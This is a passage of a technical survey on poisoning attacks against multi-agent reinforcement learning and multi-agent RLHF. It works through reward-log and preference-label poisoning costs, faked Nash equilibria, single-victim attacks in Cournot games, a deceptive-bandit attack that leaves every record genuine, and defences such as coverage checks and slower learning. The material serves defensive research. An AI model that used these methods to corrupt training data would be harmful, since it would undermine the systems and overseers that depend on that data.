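Rᵢ(target action, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Rᵢ(other action, a₋ᵢ) + ι

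The problem has one constraint for each agent i, each of its other actions, and each combination a₋ᵢ of actions by the rest of the group. Adding one variable per reward makes the absolute values in the cost linear. Standard software solves such linear problems quickly.

Before a log leaves trusted custody, a defender can run the same programme with each harmful joint policy as the target, to see which ones could be installed with only small changes to the rewards. The programme can't detect an attack afterwards, because once the log is poisoned, the attacker's target requires no further changes.

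Many learners allow for uncertainty by putting a confidence interval around each estimated reward. The attacker can separate these intervals so that the lowest plausible reward of the target action exceeds the highest plausible reward of any other action by ι, which makes the target dominant in every plausible game. If every interval extends ρ to either side, the average rewards have to differ by 2ρ + ι. The problem stays linear because the interval widths depend on how often each joint action appears, which the attacker doesn't change.

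This defeats ordinary pessimism, whose intervals allow only for random error and shrink as the data grows. Under Wu and colleagues' condition, at 95 percent confidence, about 18 records of each joint action make such an attack possible in a one-step game with two agents and two actions each. In a ten-step game with a single state, the figure is about 810 records per joint action at each step, because uncertainty accumulates over the steps. The attacker may need fewer records than this, so a smaller log isn't necessarily safe. But if a joint action is missing from the log, the attacker can't force every learner into the target.

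### Cheap and expensive games

The cost depends mainly on what Wu and colleagues call dominance gaps. For a given agent and a given combination of the others' actions, the gap is the amount by which the target action falls short of beating its best alternative, including the allowance for uncertainty. It is zero if the target action already wins by enough. In a one-step game, the minimum cost lies between the sum of all gaps times the number of records of the rarest joint action, and the same sum times the number of records of the most common one. (A small correction applies when rewards reach the limits of their range.)

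The gaps explain why installing Stag/Stag would cost slightly less than installing Hare/Hare (380 instead of 420 in the log above). But the number of records can matter more. Suppose a log has 1,000 records of Stag/Stag, 1,000 of Hare/Hare, and 10 of each mismatched outcome. A learner that uses plain averages estimates each agent's reward for leaving Stag/Stag from only 10 records. Raising those rewards from 1.9 to just over 4 costs 42 in total and changes 20 of the 2,020 records, about 1 percent. If the same number of records were spread evenly over the four outcomes, the cost would be about 2,120. Logs of a group that usually coordinates well will often be uneven in this way, because agents rarely deviate alone. Confidence intervals help defend against this attack, since a learner that uses them will give little weight to an average of ten records.

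The example assumes that the log can contain rewards above 4. Limiting rewards to a known range can force some attackers to change them by a much larger total amount. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers agents that keep learning from new play while the attacker alters their rewards. It constructs a two-agent game where the altered rewards must stay within the original range, and proves that any successful attack through rewards alone requires a total change proportional to the length of training, so the attacker can't make a few early changes and then stop.

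Checking the range or format of the rewards won't stop every attack. Han and colleagues show that an attacker restricted to two reward values can still make any joint action strictly dominant by giving each agent the higher value for its target action and the lower value for everything else. In a zero-sum game, the attacker needs three values. They recommend looking for small changes to the rewards, which raises the cost of every edit and may deter the attacker.

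### A joint attack and two separate ones

Wu and colleagues say that a joint attack can cost much less than attacking each agent separately, and illustrate this with the following game. The first number in each cell is agent 1's reward.

| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1: action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both agents to choose action 1. If agent 2 chooses action 1, agent 1 gets 3 from action 1 and 2 from action 2. If agent 2 chooses action 2, agent 1 gets 1 from action 1 and 0 from action 2. Action 1 always gives agent 1 a reward 1 higher than action 2 does, and the same holds for agent 2. Action 1 is therefore already dominant for both agents, so a joint attack doesn't need to change any rewards.

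A separate attack treats each agent as if it were alone and saw only its own actions and rewards. Agent 1 sees rewards of 3 and 1 for action 1, and 2 and 0 for action 2. Which action looks better depends on how often each reward appears. Suppose the log has 20 records of each outcome where the agents choose the same action and 80 of each where they choose different actions. Action 1 averages 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 and action 2 averages 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6. To make action 1 look better, the attacker must shift 100 rewards by an average of 0.2, which costs 20 per agent and 40 in total.

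This proves that an attacker who ignores the structure of the game may make edits it doesn't need. But how much editing it could avoid depends on the log. With equal numbers of records for each outcome, action 1 averages 2 and action 2 averages 1, so the separate attack needs no edits either. The two attacks also suit different learners. On the uneven log, agents that ignore each other would both learn action 2, so the joint attack, which makes no edits, would fail.

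In Stag and Hare, the comparison is reversed, and the attack on separate learners requires a smaller change to the rewards than the dominance attack. With 100 records of each outcome, separate learners see an average reward of 2 for Stag and 1.9 for Hare, so an attacker can make them hunt hare by changing the rewards by a total of 40. The dominance attack requires a total change of 420. The attack on separate learners requires less because it relies on the agents ignoring each other.

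Neither game includes a comparison between a group and a single agent, which the claim about amplification requires. Wu and colleagues' example also involves no damage, since the target gives both agents their highest possible reward.

### More agents raise the bill but not the price per reward

The same paper contains a result that seems to favour the defender. In its most expensive example, every agent gets the lowest possible reward, −b, for its target action and the highest, b, for anything else. With n agents, A actions each and N records of every joint action, the attack costs at least

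N × n × A^(n−1) × (2b + 2ρ + ι)

because the attacker has to reverse the gap for each agent and each combination of the others' actions. The cost grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The log grows exponentially too. It must contain N × A^n records with n rewards each, or N × n × A^n rewards in total. Dividing the cost by this number gives (2b + 2ρ + ι) / A, which doesn't depend on n. The table shows this for two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, 100 records per joint action, and negligible ρ and ι.

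| | 1 agent | 2 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 200 | 400 | 3,200 |
| Rewards in the log | 200 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Minimum cost | 200 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Cost per reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Records to change | just over 100 | just over 200 | just over 1,600 |

Epsilon-corruption counts the records changed rather than the total change, but the last row is also a constant fraction. To reverse agent 1's preference between any two joint actions that differ only in what agent 1 does, the attacker must change at least half of their combined records. Changing every agent's reward in just over half the records of each joint action is enough for the whole group.

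With more actions, extra agents offer some protection by this measure. If each agent has ten actions, an attacker who changes only rewards must alter about 10 percent of the records for one agent, 18 percent for two and 34 percent for five, because some of the edits for different agents fall in different records. The fraction never rises above about one half, even though this kind of game takes the most tampering to poison. If each target action falls short by only 0.1, the average change per reward is 0.1/A for any number of agents.

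A large group of agents is therefore safer against someone who has to make each edit individually, such as an intruder changing records by hand. Its size gives much less protection against someone who controls a fixed share of the data, such as a contractor who supplies 5 percent of it.

### Faking a Nash equilibrium

An attacker does not need dominance if the learner is known to compute Nash equilibria. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for two-player zero-sum games. The attack is certain to work only if the target is the unique Nash equilibrium of every game that the learner might find plausible after seeing the poisoned data.

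Results for single agents don't apply directly because a lone agent has no equilibria to choose between. It may have several optimal policies, but they all earn the same reward. With several agents, an attacker may achieve nothing by making the target an equilibrium, because it may already be one. In the stag hunt, for example, Hare/Hare is an equilibrium even without poisoning.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a deterministic target is the unique Nash equilibrium exactly when each player would strictly lose by deviating from it alone. If R is the payoff to player 1, this means

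R(other action, target) < R(target, target) < R(target, other action)

for every other action. The condition involves only outcomes where at least one player follows the target, so the log doesn't have to cover the rest. With three actions each, that is five outcomes instead of nine.

In one test, the log contained five outcomes of rock-paper-scissors, once each, and the target was for both players to choose rock. The attack changed the payoff for rock against paper from −1 to 0.01 and the payoff for paper against rock from 1 to −0.01, at a cost of 2.02. Pushing both payoffs to their limits would have cost 4. The dominance attack was impossible because four outcomes were missing from the log. With both players choosing rock, either could gain 1 in the true game by switching to paper. The true Nash gap is therefore 2, so the usual measure captures this damage, unlike the damage from a move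 from Stag/Stag to Hare/Hare.

The researchers also tested their attack on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. With 100 records per outcome, their attack cost 99.47 on average, compared with 198.38 for the dominance attack. This comparison may overstate the saving, because raising the average payoff of one outcome by just over 1 makes the target dominant for both players in this game. The dominance figure is probably doubled because it counts each player's rewards separately, although one edit changes both in a zero-sum game.

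The uniqueness condition doesn't carry over to games with shared interests. In Stag and Hare, an agent is strictly worse off if it alone deviates from Stag/Stag or Hare/Hare, so both are equilibria and neither is unique. An attacker could still make Hare/Hare unique by changing only one agent's rewards, but McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Inception* that forcing arbitrary behaviour requires changing both players' rewards.

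Equilibria in which players randomise are harder to fake. A tiny change in the rewards shifts the probabilities, so the games in a confidence set can't all share the same randomised equilibrium. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023) install such equilibria in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, but only by giving the players the exact payoffs. They also observe that a deterministic equilibrium may arouse suspicion, since most games have randomised ones. A defender can therefore treat a single best action in the learned version of a competitive game like rock-paper-scissors as a reason to check the data.

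### From numerical rewards to preference labels

None of these attacks changes a preference label. Labels are binary and carry information only about reward differences, but dominance also depends only on reward differences between outcomes where one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs.

A larger reward gap raises the cost of poisoning preference labels less than it raises the cost of poisoning logged rewards. Suppose an agent's reward is D higher for the better of two outcomes, the learner estimates this difference only from direct comparisons, and honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The attacker must change enough labels to bring the better outcome's share below one half. This takes 38 percent of the labels at D = 2 and 50 percent at D = 20, while the cost of poisoning logged rewards rises tenfold.

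A full calculation for Stag and Hare shows how much the estimate depends on the learner. Suppose people compare each of the six pairs of outcomes 10,000 times, giving one label per agent each time, and the learner fits one Bradley-Terry model per agent to all 60,000 comparisons. Because every pair appears equally often, each model ranks the outcomes by the number of comparisons they win.

For agent 1, Stag/Stag wins about 27,640 comparisons, and the outcome where it alone chooses Hare wins about 14,790. The attacker has to close this gap of 12,850 to make Hare dominant. Flipping a label in which Stag/Stag beat that Hare outcome narrows the gap by 2, and flipping one in which it beat any other outcome narrows it by 1. Each sample has a label for each agent, so rewriting one comparison between Stag/Stag and a mismatched outcome can narrow one agent's gap by 2 and the other's by 1. The attacker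 needs about 4,280 samples for each of the two mismatched outcomes, or 8,570 in total.

The table compares this with two other learners for which each hunter's reward also falls from 4 to 1.9. The single agent controls both hunters, and its labels depend on their average reward.

| Learner | Samples the attacker must change | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent controlling both hunters | about 6,250 | 10.4% |
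| Two agents, Hare made dominant for both | about 8,570 | 14.3% |
| Two agents using risk dominance | about 400 | 0.7% |

Making Hare dominant takes more poison than misleading the single agent, but making it risk-dominant takes only about one-sixteenth as much as misleading the single agent. In this game, at least, the amplification again comes from how the agents choose between equilibria. The calculation assumes the attacker can change only labels. Epsilon-corruption also allows new trajectories, which could reduce the poison needed for all three attacks.

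### What researchers have proved for one agent

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many invented comparisons an attacker must add to a preference dataset to make a single agent learn a target policy. The attacker knows the environment and can produce a pair of trajectories with any desired difference in features.

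If there is no existing data, very few poisoned comparisons are enough. Let ω be the vector of reward weights that the attacker wants the agent to learn, and let λ be the strength of the fit's penalty on large weights. Then λ‖ω‖² / 0.28 copies of one well-chosen comparison, rounded up, are enough. With λ = 0.1 and ‖ω‖ = 2, that is two copies.

The attacker has to outweigh the existing data, unless it already favours the target policy, in which case no poisoned comparisons are needed. Otherwise, the number of comparisons that Nika and colleagues (2025) prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, other things being equal. As in the result for many agents, more data means more poisoned comparisons, but not necessarily a larger fraction of them. The bound is only an upper limit, so an attack that uses fewer comparisons may exist.

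The paper also studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without first fitting a reward function. DPO keeps the policy close to a reference policy, and the analysis suggests that it resists attack better, relative to RLHF, when the target is far from that reference. For DPO, the paper proves a minimum number of poisoned comparisons that an attack needs. Defenders would most like to have this kind of result, but the formula subtracts the number of existing comparisons. If λ = 1 and the policies' parameters are a distance of 10 apart, the minimum is about 360 minus the size of the dataset, so it guarantees nothing for datasets with more than about 360 comparisons.

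These theorems don't cover flipped labels, which Nika and colleagues leave to future work, or settings with several agents. The single-agent attack repeats a pair of trajectories whose difference in features points in the direction of the desired reward weights. In multi-agent data, each pair has a separate label for every agent but only one difference in features. If the attacker wants different weights for different agents, repeating a single pair isn't enough, and the number of poisoned comparisons may have to grow with the number of agents.

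## Estimating the damage when only one agent's feedback is poisoned

An attacker may be able to poison only one agent's feedback, for example because a single contractor supplies it. The other agents then learn from clean feedback but still react to the poisoned agent's actions. In *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proved that poisoning one agent can move a whole group away from its equilibrium, and that the poison needed per round shrinks towards zero as training goes on.

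The agents learn online by playing the same game repeatedly. After each round, each agent sees only its own numerical payoff, not the other agents' payoffs or what a different action would have earned. The attacker changes the payoff that one agent, the victim, sees.

### A game with only one equilibrium

The theorem covers strongly monotone games, in which each agent i chooses a quantity xᵢ. Let vᵢ(x) be the slope of agent i's payoff, meaning how fast its payoff would rise if it increased its own quantity slightly. A game is strongly monotone if there is a β > 0 such that, for any two joint choices x and x′,

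sum over i of (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) × (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) ≤ −β ‖x′ − x‖²

This condition is a stronger form of the strict monotonicity that made the risk-averse equilibrium unique. The further the group moves, the harder the agents' combined incentives push back. The game therefore has only one Nash equilibrium, so the attacker can't shift the group from one equilibrium to another, as is possible in Stag and Hare, and has to move the equilibrium itself.

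A standard example is Cournot competition, where n firms sell the same product and the price falls as their total output S rises. With the parameters that Yao and colleagues use, the price is 10 − 0.05S and each unit costs 1 to make, so a firm i that produces xᵢ units makes a profit of xᵢ(9 − 0.05S). Its most profitable output is 90 minus half of what the other firms produce. With ten firms, each produces 16.36 units at equilibrium and earns 13.39.

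### Why the attack gets cheaper over time

The attacker shows the victim the payoff it would have earned with a quantity δ higher than the one it chose, plus a correction that doesn't depend on the victim's choice. This makes the victim's best quantity appear δ lower than it is. The attacker picks the correction so that the false and true payoffs are equal at this apparent best quantity.

For the Cournot game with δ = 5, the rule comes down to

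reported profit = true profit − 0.5 × (victim's output − target)

where the target is always 5 below the victim's true best response to the other firms. Suppose all ten firms start at 16.36, so the target is 11.36. At its current output the victim earns 13.39 but sees 10.89. If it tries 11.36, it earns 12.14 and sees 12.14. The lower output looks better, although it is really worse by 1.25.

Each edit is half the victim's distance from the target, so the attacker makes smaller edits as the victim learns and gets closer to the target. If the distance shrinks like t^(−1/4), where t is the number of rounds played, the edits fall to 10 percent of their first-round size by round 10,000 and to about 3 percent by round 1,000,000. The total size of the edits over T rounds then grows like T^0.75, which is slower than T.

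The attacker needs to know the victim's payoff function and see the other agents' actions, but doesn't need to know the other agents' payoffs or which learning algorithm they use, as long as the algorithm converges. The theorem also limits δ, because too large a shift could leave the falsified game without a unique equilibrium. Cournot competition has no such limit. In a Tullock contest, where agents spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize, the largest shift for which Yao and colleagues can guarantee success shrinks as more agents take part.

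### A shift of 5 becomes a shift of 9.09

If the other nine firms kept their outputs fixed, the victim would cut its output by 5, from 16.36 to 11.36. But when the victim produces less, the price rises and the others expand, which lowers the price again and gives the victim a reason to cut further.

To find where this ends, note that "90 minus half of what the others produce" is the same condition as xᵢ = 180 − S. For the victim, lowering the best response by δ changes this to x₁ = 180 − S − 2δ. Adding up the conditions for all n firms gives

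S = (180n − 2δ) / (n + 1)

Total output therefore falls by 2δ/(n + 1), and each of the other firms raises its output by the same amount. The victim's output falls by 2δ − 2δ/(n + 1), which is

δ × 2n / (n + 1)

With n = 10 and δ = 5, the victim's output falls by 9.09, to 7.27, and every other firm's rises by 0.91, to 17.27. The factor 2n/(n + 1) is 1 for a single firm, 1.33 for two and 1.82 for ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of firms grows. In this game, interaction therefore amplifies the victim's change in behaviour but never more than doubles it.

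The effect on profits is larger. The table also includes the opposite attack, which makes the victim's best output look 5 higher than it is.

| | No attack | Victim produces less | Victim produces more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's output | 16.36 | 7.27 | 25.45 |
| Output of each other firm | 16.36 | 17.27 | 15.45 |
| Victim's profit | 13.39 | 6.28 | 19.67 |
| Profit of each other firm | 13.39 | 14.92 | 11.94 |
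| Total profit | 133.9 | 140.5 | 127.1 |
| Nash gap | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the first attack, the victim loses 7.11. It would have lost only 1.25 if the others had not reacted, so their reaction multiplies its loss by almost six. The Nash gap is 1.25 in both cases because it leaves out this reaction. It would also be 1.25 for a lone firm misled by the same amount, so someone who compared only Nash gaps would conclude that interaction made no difference.

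The second attack harms the firms whose feedback is clean. The poisoned firm overproduces and the others cut back, and each of them loses 1.45 while the poisoned firm gains 6.28. An audit that looked for an agent doing unusually badly would therefore miss the poisoned one.

### Faster learning tolerates less poison

How much corruption a group can tolerate depends on how fast it learns. Yao and colleagues describe speed by a number α, where the distance to equilibrium shrinks like t^(−α) without an attack. The fastest possible rate in this setting is α = 0.25, and an algorithm called MD-SCB achieves it. They prove two limits for a total corruption of T^ρ:

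- If ρ is below 1 − α, MD-SCB still converges to the original equilibrium, whatever the attacker does.
- If ρ is at least 1 − 2α/3, their attack moves the equilibrium for any algorithm that learns at rate α.

At the fastest rate, the group therefore tolerates corruption up to about T^0.75, and corruption of about T^0.83 is enough to shift the equilibrium. The table gives both limits for a million rounds. It assumes payoffs between 0 and 1 and omits constants that depend on the game, so the rows are best compared with each other.

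| α | Remaining distance, no attack | Corruption tolerated | Enough to shift the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.13 | 126,000 | 251,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 501,000 | 631,000 |

Dividing the total corruption the group can tolerate by the million rounds gives the average edit it can withstand per round. Ignoring constants, this is about as large as the error the group would have had without the poisoning.

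Yao and colleagues leave open what happens between the two limits. At least in the Cournot game, the gap seems to come from the proof rather than the attack. The proof separates rounds where play is close to the new equilibrium from rounds where play is far from it, and assumes the largest possible edit in every far round. But in the Cournot game the edit is at most a constant times the distance from the new equilibrium, and the average distance shrinks like t^(−α). The attack therefore needs a total edit of only about T^(1−α), or T^0.75 at the fastest rate, which is where the guarantee for MD-SCB stops.

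### Slowing down as a defence

A defender can choose a version lower in the table by changing the learning-rate schedule. MD-SCB takes steps proportional to t^(−φ) in round t. The fastest version uses φ = 0.5, and the versions in the other two rows use 0.7 and 0.9. With a larger φ, steps shrink faster, so a false payoff late in training moves the agent less. A true payoff also moves it less, which slows learning.

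For corruption of T^ρ, the best guarantee comes from φ = (2/3)(ρ + 1/2). The squared distance to the original equilibrium then shrinks at least as fast as T^(−2(1−ρ)/3). This holds for any ρ below 1, but convergence can be extremely slow. If ρ = 0.9, reducing the squared distance to a hundredth takes 10^30 rounds according to the bound, again leaving out constants. The fastest version needs 10,000 rounds without an attack. The defence is realistic only against much weaker attacks, and it gives no guarantee at ρ = 1, when the attacker can corrupt a fixed share of all feedback.

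The defender must also guess ρ in advance. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) avoids this with learning rules that adapt to an unknown amount of corruption. Their guarantees limit regret, which is how much more an agent could have gained by playing differently. In two-player zero-sum games, one term in the regret bound grows with the square root of the players' total deviation from the prescribed rule, so four times as much deviation only doubles that term.

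False payoffs do more damage to a player than a misbehaving opponent does. According to *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026), a player's regret must in the worst case grow in direct proportion to the corruption of its own feedback, but it grows only with the square root of the opponent's deviations. The victim therefore still suffers damage under adaptive rules, even though they remove the guesswork. In both papers, agents also have more information than in Yao and colleagues' work, since each agent observes how well all its actions would have done on average.

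### What the experiments measured

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on Cournot games with 10, 50 and 100 firms, running each setting 20 times. They attacked one firm with a shift of 10 and limited every firm's output to between 0 and 50. The firms kept approaching the equilibrium without an attack, but under attack they stopped at a distance from it for all three group sizes. Attacking the faster versions of MD-SCB required less total corruption, as the theory predicts. MAMD, an older and slower algorithm, gave similar results.

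With MD-SCB, the distance from the original equilibrium shrank as the number of firms grew. The researchers see this as consistent with their theorem, whose lower bound on the shift falls roughly like 1/n in Cournot games. But a falling lower bound doesn't mean the shift also falls. For ten firms and δ = 5, the bound is 0.91, while the equilibrium moves by 9.49 when the changes of all ten firms are combined. The shift grows slightly with n under the exact formula.

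The floor at zero output is a better explanation. Firms in larger groups are smaller, and a firm that makes 1.78 units can't cut its output by 19.80 units.

| Firms | Original output per firm | Cut by the formula (δ = 10) | Largest possible cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.36 | 18.18 | 16.36 |
| 50 | 3.53 | 19.61 | 3.53 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 19.80 | 1.78 |

The victim reaches the floor in all three cases, so the measured shift mostly reflects the size of a firm. A large group isn't meaningfully safer here, because the attacker can still shut the victim down completely.

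The paper is inconsistent about the size of the shift, which complicates this explanation. The main text gives it as 10, but an appendix describes what seems to be the same experiment with a shift of −10, which would make the victim produce more. The floor would then play no role, and the equilibrium should move by 19.0, 19.8 and 19.9 for the three group sizes. Yet the appendix also reports a decline. If −10 is correct, the runs may have ended before they settled. The appendix also reports lower total welfare under attack, which does fit −10, since total profit with ten firms would fall from 133.9 to 120.3. With MAMD, the researchers found no clear relation between group size and shift.

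They also suggest that the possible shift shrinks like 1/n when one agent is poisoned, but not when many are. In the Cournot game, however, the shift doesn't shrink even when only one firm is poisoned. If an attacker spreads shifts with the same combined size of 5 over all ten firms, the equilibrium moves by at most 10, compared with 9.49 for a single victim. The attacker does gain control over the direction of the movement, because it can choose which firms' outputs rise and which fall.

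### Targets that stay expensive

The Cournot attack requires little manipulation because the attacker accepts whatever equilibrium results from a convenient shift. Forcing a group into one particular behaviour can require far more, even with access to every agent's rewards. The two-agent game mentioned in the previous section, which Guanlin Liu and Lifeng Lai construct in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows why.

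The game has two steps. In each, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect, and rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker wants both agents to defect in both steps. If both defect in the first step, each gets 0.2, and they have a 90 percent chance of moving to a bad state, where joint defection gives each agent 0.1, and a 10 percent chance of moving to a good state, where it gives each 0.9. If either cooperates in the first step, these chances are reversed. Assuming both defect in the second step, each agent's expected reward in that step is 0.18 if both defected in the first and 0.82 otherwise.

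To make defection attractive, the attacker has to outweigh this difference of 0.64. It can report a reward of 0 to an agent that cooperates in the first step, which requires no changes once the agents have stopped cooperating. Rewards can't go below 0, so this favours defecting by only its true reward of 0.2 and leaves 0.44 to make up. For that, the attacker has to change rewards that the agents receive while they are doing what it wants. The smallest total change comes from lowering the 0.9 in the good state to about 0.35. Obedient agents reach that state in one episode out of ten, so the average change stays at 0.055 per agent per episode however long training runs, or about 110,000 in total for both agents over a million episodes.

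The same pattern appeared in simulations of ten million episodes. With the reward attack that Liu and Lai tested, the total tampering grew in proportion to time when the target was to defect everywhere. It levelled off when the target was to cooperate in the first step and in the bad state, and to defect only in the good state. An attacker who can also override the agents' actions doesn't have this problem, as long as the target behaviour always earns some reward.

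An attack needs little falsification in the long run if the agents' true rewards give them no reason to change once they behave as the attacker wants. The attacker then only has to falsify the rewards they see when they try something else. The Cournot attack meets this condition by design, unless the target output is below the floor of zero. With ten firms and a shift of 10, the target is −1, which the victim can't reach. The attacker's rule then subtracts 1 from the victim's profit in every round, so a firm that produces nothing appears to lose money. A more careful attacker could avoid this by making the true and false profit curves meet at zero output.

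Some target policies take little poisoning to induce and others take a lot, whether the attacker faces one agent or a group. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for a single agent whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test checks whether an attacker can make the target policy strictly best in every state it reaches without changing the rewards along its own path. If so, the poisoning required grows more slowly than time. If not, it grows at least in proportion to time, even against a learner with no defences. The paper applies the test to learned approximations of three simulated control tasks. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 percent of the cases the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88 to 93 percent of those it classed as robust. Because slow growth in the poisoning required also occurs with a single agent,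 it is not evidence that interaction amplifies poisoning; that evidence comes from the factor of 2n/(n + 1) and the victim's larger loss of profit.

### Shifting the equilibrium without false payoffs

In a group, another agent can mislead the victim through its own actions, which can't happen to a lone agent. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies two agents that learn by trial and error. Each varies its action slightly at random and checks whether the result is better or worse. If the deceiver can partly observe the victim's random variations, it can tie its own variations to them. In a market, for example, it could raise its output whenever the victim tries a higher one. The victim then sees the price drop and attributes the drop to its own increase.

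Every payoff the victim sees is genuine, so checking the records for tampering would find nothing. In a simulated game where two agents divide their demand between two resources, the deceiver saw a noisy version of the victim's variations 75 percent of the time. The victim's demand fell from 0.67 and 2 to about 0.48 and 1.44, and the deceiver's cost fell by 1.15. The attack fails if the leaked signal is uncorrelated with the variation the victim actually uses. Drawing a new variation after the leak, or secretly flipping its sign half the time, returned both agents to the original equilibrium.

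### From online payoffs to stored comparisons

Multi-agent RLHF, as Nika and colleagues define it, learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, so most of the results above on how much an attacker must falsify don't carry over to it. In the online attack, the attacker has to falsify less over time because the victim gradually stops trying the actions whose payoffs need falsifying. A stored dataset doesn't change as the agent learns, so the attacker has to alter it before training, including everything it contains about actions that the trained agent will never take.

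The budgets also measure different things. Yao and colleagues add up the sizes of the edits, and their attacker makes a small edit in almost every round. Epsilon-corruption limits how many samples the attacker can change, so an epsilon of 1 percent rules out this attack. But an attacker who changes 1 percent of the payoffs by the full range from 0 to 1 has a total budget of 0.01T, which exceeds T^0.75 once T is above 100 million. Tolerance for slowly growing corruption therefore doesn't protect against a fixed share of bad data.

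Labels are also coarser than payoffs, since an attacker can flip a label but can't change it slightly. Suppose people compared the victim's outputs of 16.36 and 11.36, with profit as the reward in the Bradley-Terry model. The true profit difference of 1.25 would give the higher output 78 percent of the labels. The online attack reverses the difference to −1.25, which would give the higher output only 22 percent. To produce the same effect through labels, an attacker would have to flip about 55 percent of the labels for this pair.

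The equilibrium calculation still applies because it doesn't depend on what made the victim's reward wrong. If poisoned labels shift one firm's fitted best response by 5 and the learner computes the Nash equilibrium of the fitted game, that firm's output still changes by 9.09 and the other nine firms still adjust. All ten policies would be different, even though nine of the ten reward models would be accurate and checking those nine individually would find no errors.

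## Checking that the data covers each agent's possible deviations

Records of agents playing a Nash equilibrium aren't enough to confirm that their strategies form an equilibrium, because the records leave out what an agent would receive if it deviated. The training data therefore has to include deviations, although groups that coordinate well rarely produce them.

### Why one good policy is enough for a single agent

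Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, point out that a single agent can learn from data that covers only the best policy. The reason is pessimism. Let V(π) be the true expected reward of policy π, and L(π) the lowest value that is still plausible given the data. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest L. If π* is the best policy, then

V(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π*)

When the data covers π* well, L(π*) is close to V(π*), so the chosen policy is nearly as good as the best one. The learner avoids policies that the data covers poorly, and it never has to determine their values.

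With several agents, the learner has to determine whether any agent could gain by deviating. To rule this out, it must check that even the highest plausible value of each deviation is too low for the agent to gain, since a low plausible value doesn't show that the deviation is unprofitable.

Zhang and colleagues, who began the theoretical work on multi-agent RLHF, use two small games to prove that this can be impossible. In both games, two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. Agent 1 wants the payoff to be high and agent 2 wants it to be low.

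| Agent 1's action, agent 2's action | In the data? | Payoff in game A | Payoff in game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 2 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

In game A, the equilibrium is for both agents to choose action 1, since either would lose 0.5 by switching. In game B, either agent would gain 0.5 by switching away from that outcome, and the equilibrium is for both to choose action 2. The data contains only these two outcomes, so it covers the equilibrium of each game. But the two outcomes are worth the same, so the labels split evenly in both games and a learner can't tell which game it is in, however many comparisons it has.

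Randomising doesn't help much. If the agents choose action 1 with probabilities p and q, the Nash gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in game A and (p + q)/2 in game B. The two gaps add up to 1, so every learner has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games.

Learning by copying experts has the same problem. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* shows that records of experts playing an equilibrium don't guarantee that a learner can find one if the records leave out the relevant deviations and the learner can't ask for more data.

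### Three kinds of coverage

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of coverage:

- Single-policy coverage: the data contains enough information about one Nash equilibrium.
- Unilateral coverage: it also contains enough about every joint policy that differs from that equilibrium in one agent's behaviour.
- Uniform coverage: it contains enough about every joint policy.

Unilateral coverage requires far less data than uniform coverage when there are many agents. With five agents and four actions each, uniform coverage includes all 4⁵ = 1,024 joint actions. If each agent always takes the same action at equilibrium, unilateral coverage needs only that joint action and the three ways each agent can deviate from it, which is 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 joint actions. With ten agents, the numbers are 1,048,576 and 31.

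The saving is smaller when agents randomise their actions in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses all nine joint actions. In games with several steps, the data must also cover situations that arise only after an agent has deviated.

To see why unilateral coverage is enough, suppose the learner estimates the Nash gap of every joint policy cautiously. It uses the highest plausible value of each agent's best deviation and the lowest plausible value of staying put. The estimate is then very unlikely to be below the true gap. If the data covers an equilibrium and its deviations, the estimate for that equilibrium is close to zero. The learner picks the joint policy with the smallest estimate, so the true gap of that policy must be close to zero as well. It doesn't need to know in advance which equilibrium the data covers. (The bound that Zhang and colleagues print doesn't grow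 with the number of agents, but the last step of their proof seems to lose that factor.)

No coverage condition weaker than unilateral coverage works for all games, and current research still relies on it. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to games in which players hold private information, and measures coverage for the equilibrium that the data covers best.

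However, that equilibrium may be a bad one. In Stag and Hare, data on Hare/Hare and the two mismatched outcomes provides unilateral coverage of Hare/Hare but includes no examples of both agents hunting stag. A learner could reach a Nash gap of zero with this data and never find the outcome that gives each agent 4.

### Coverage as a condition on features

When rewards are linear in d features, a covariance matrix shows how much information the data contains about each direction in feature space. Let φ be the list of features of a state and joint action, and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ over the data at a given step. For any direction x of length 1, xᵀΣx is the average squared size of the features along x. If this is zero, the data contains no information about that direction. In a one-step game where each joint action has its own feature, Σ records how often each joint action occurs.

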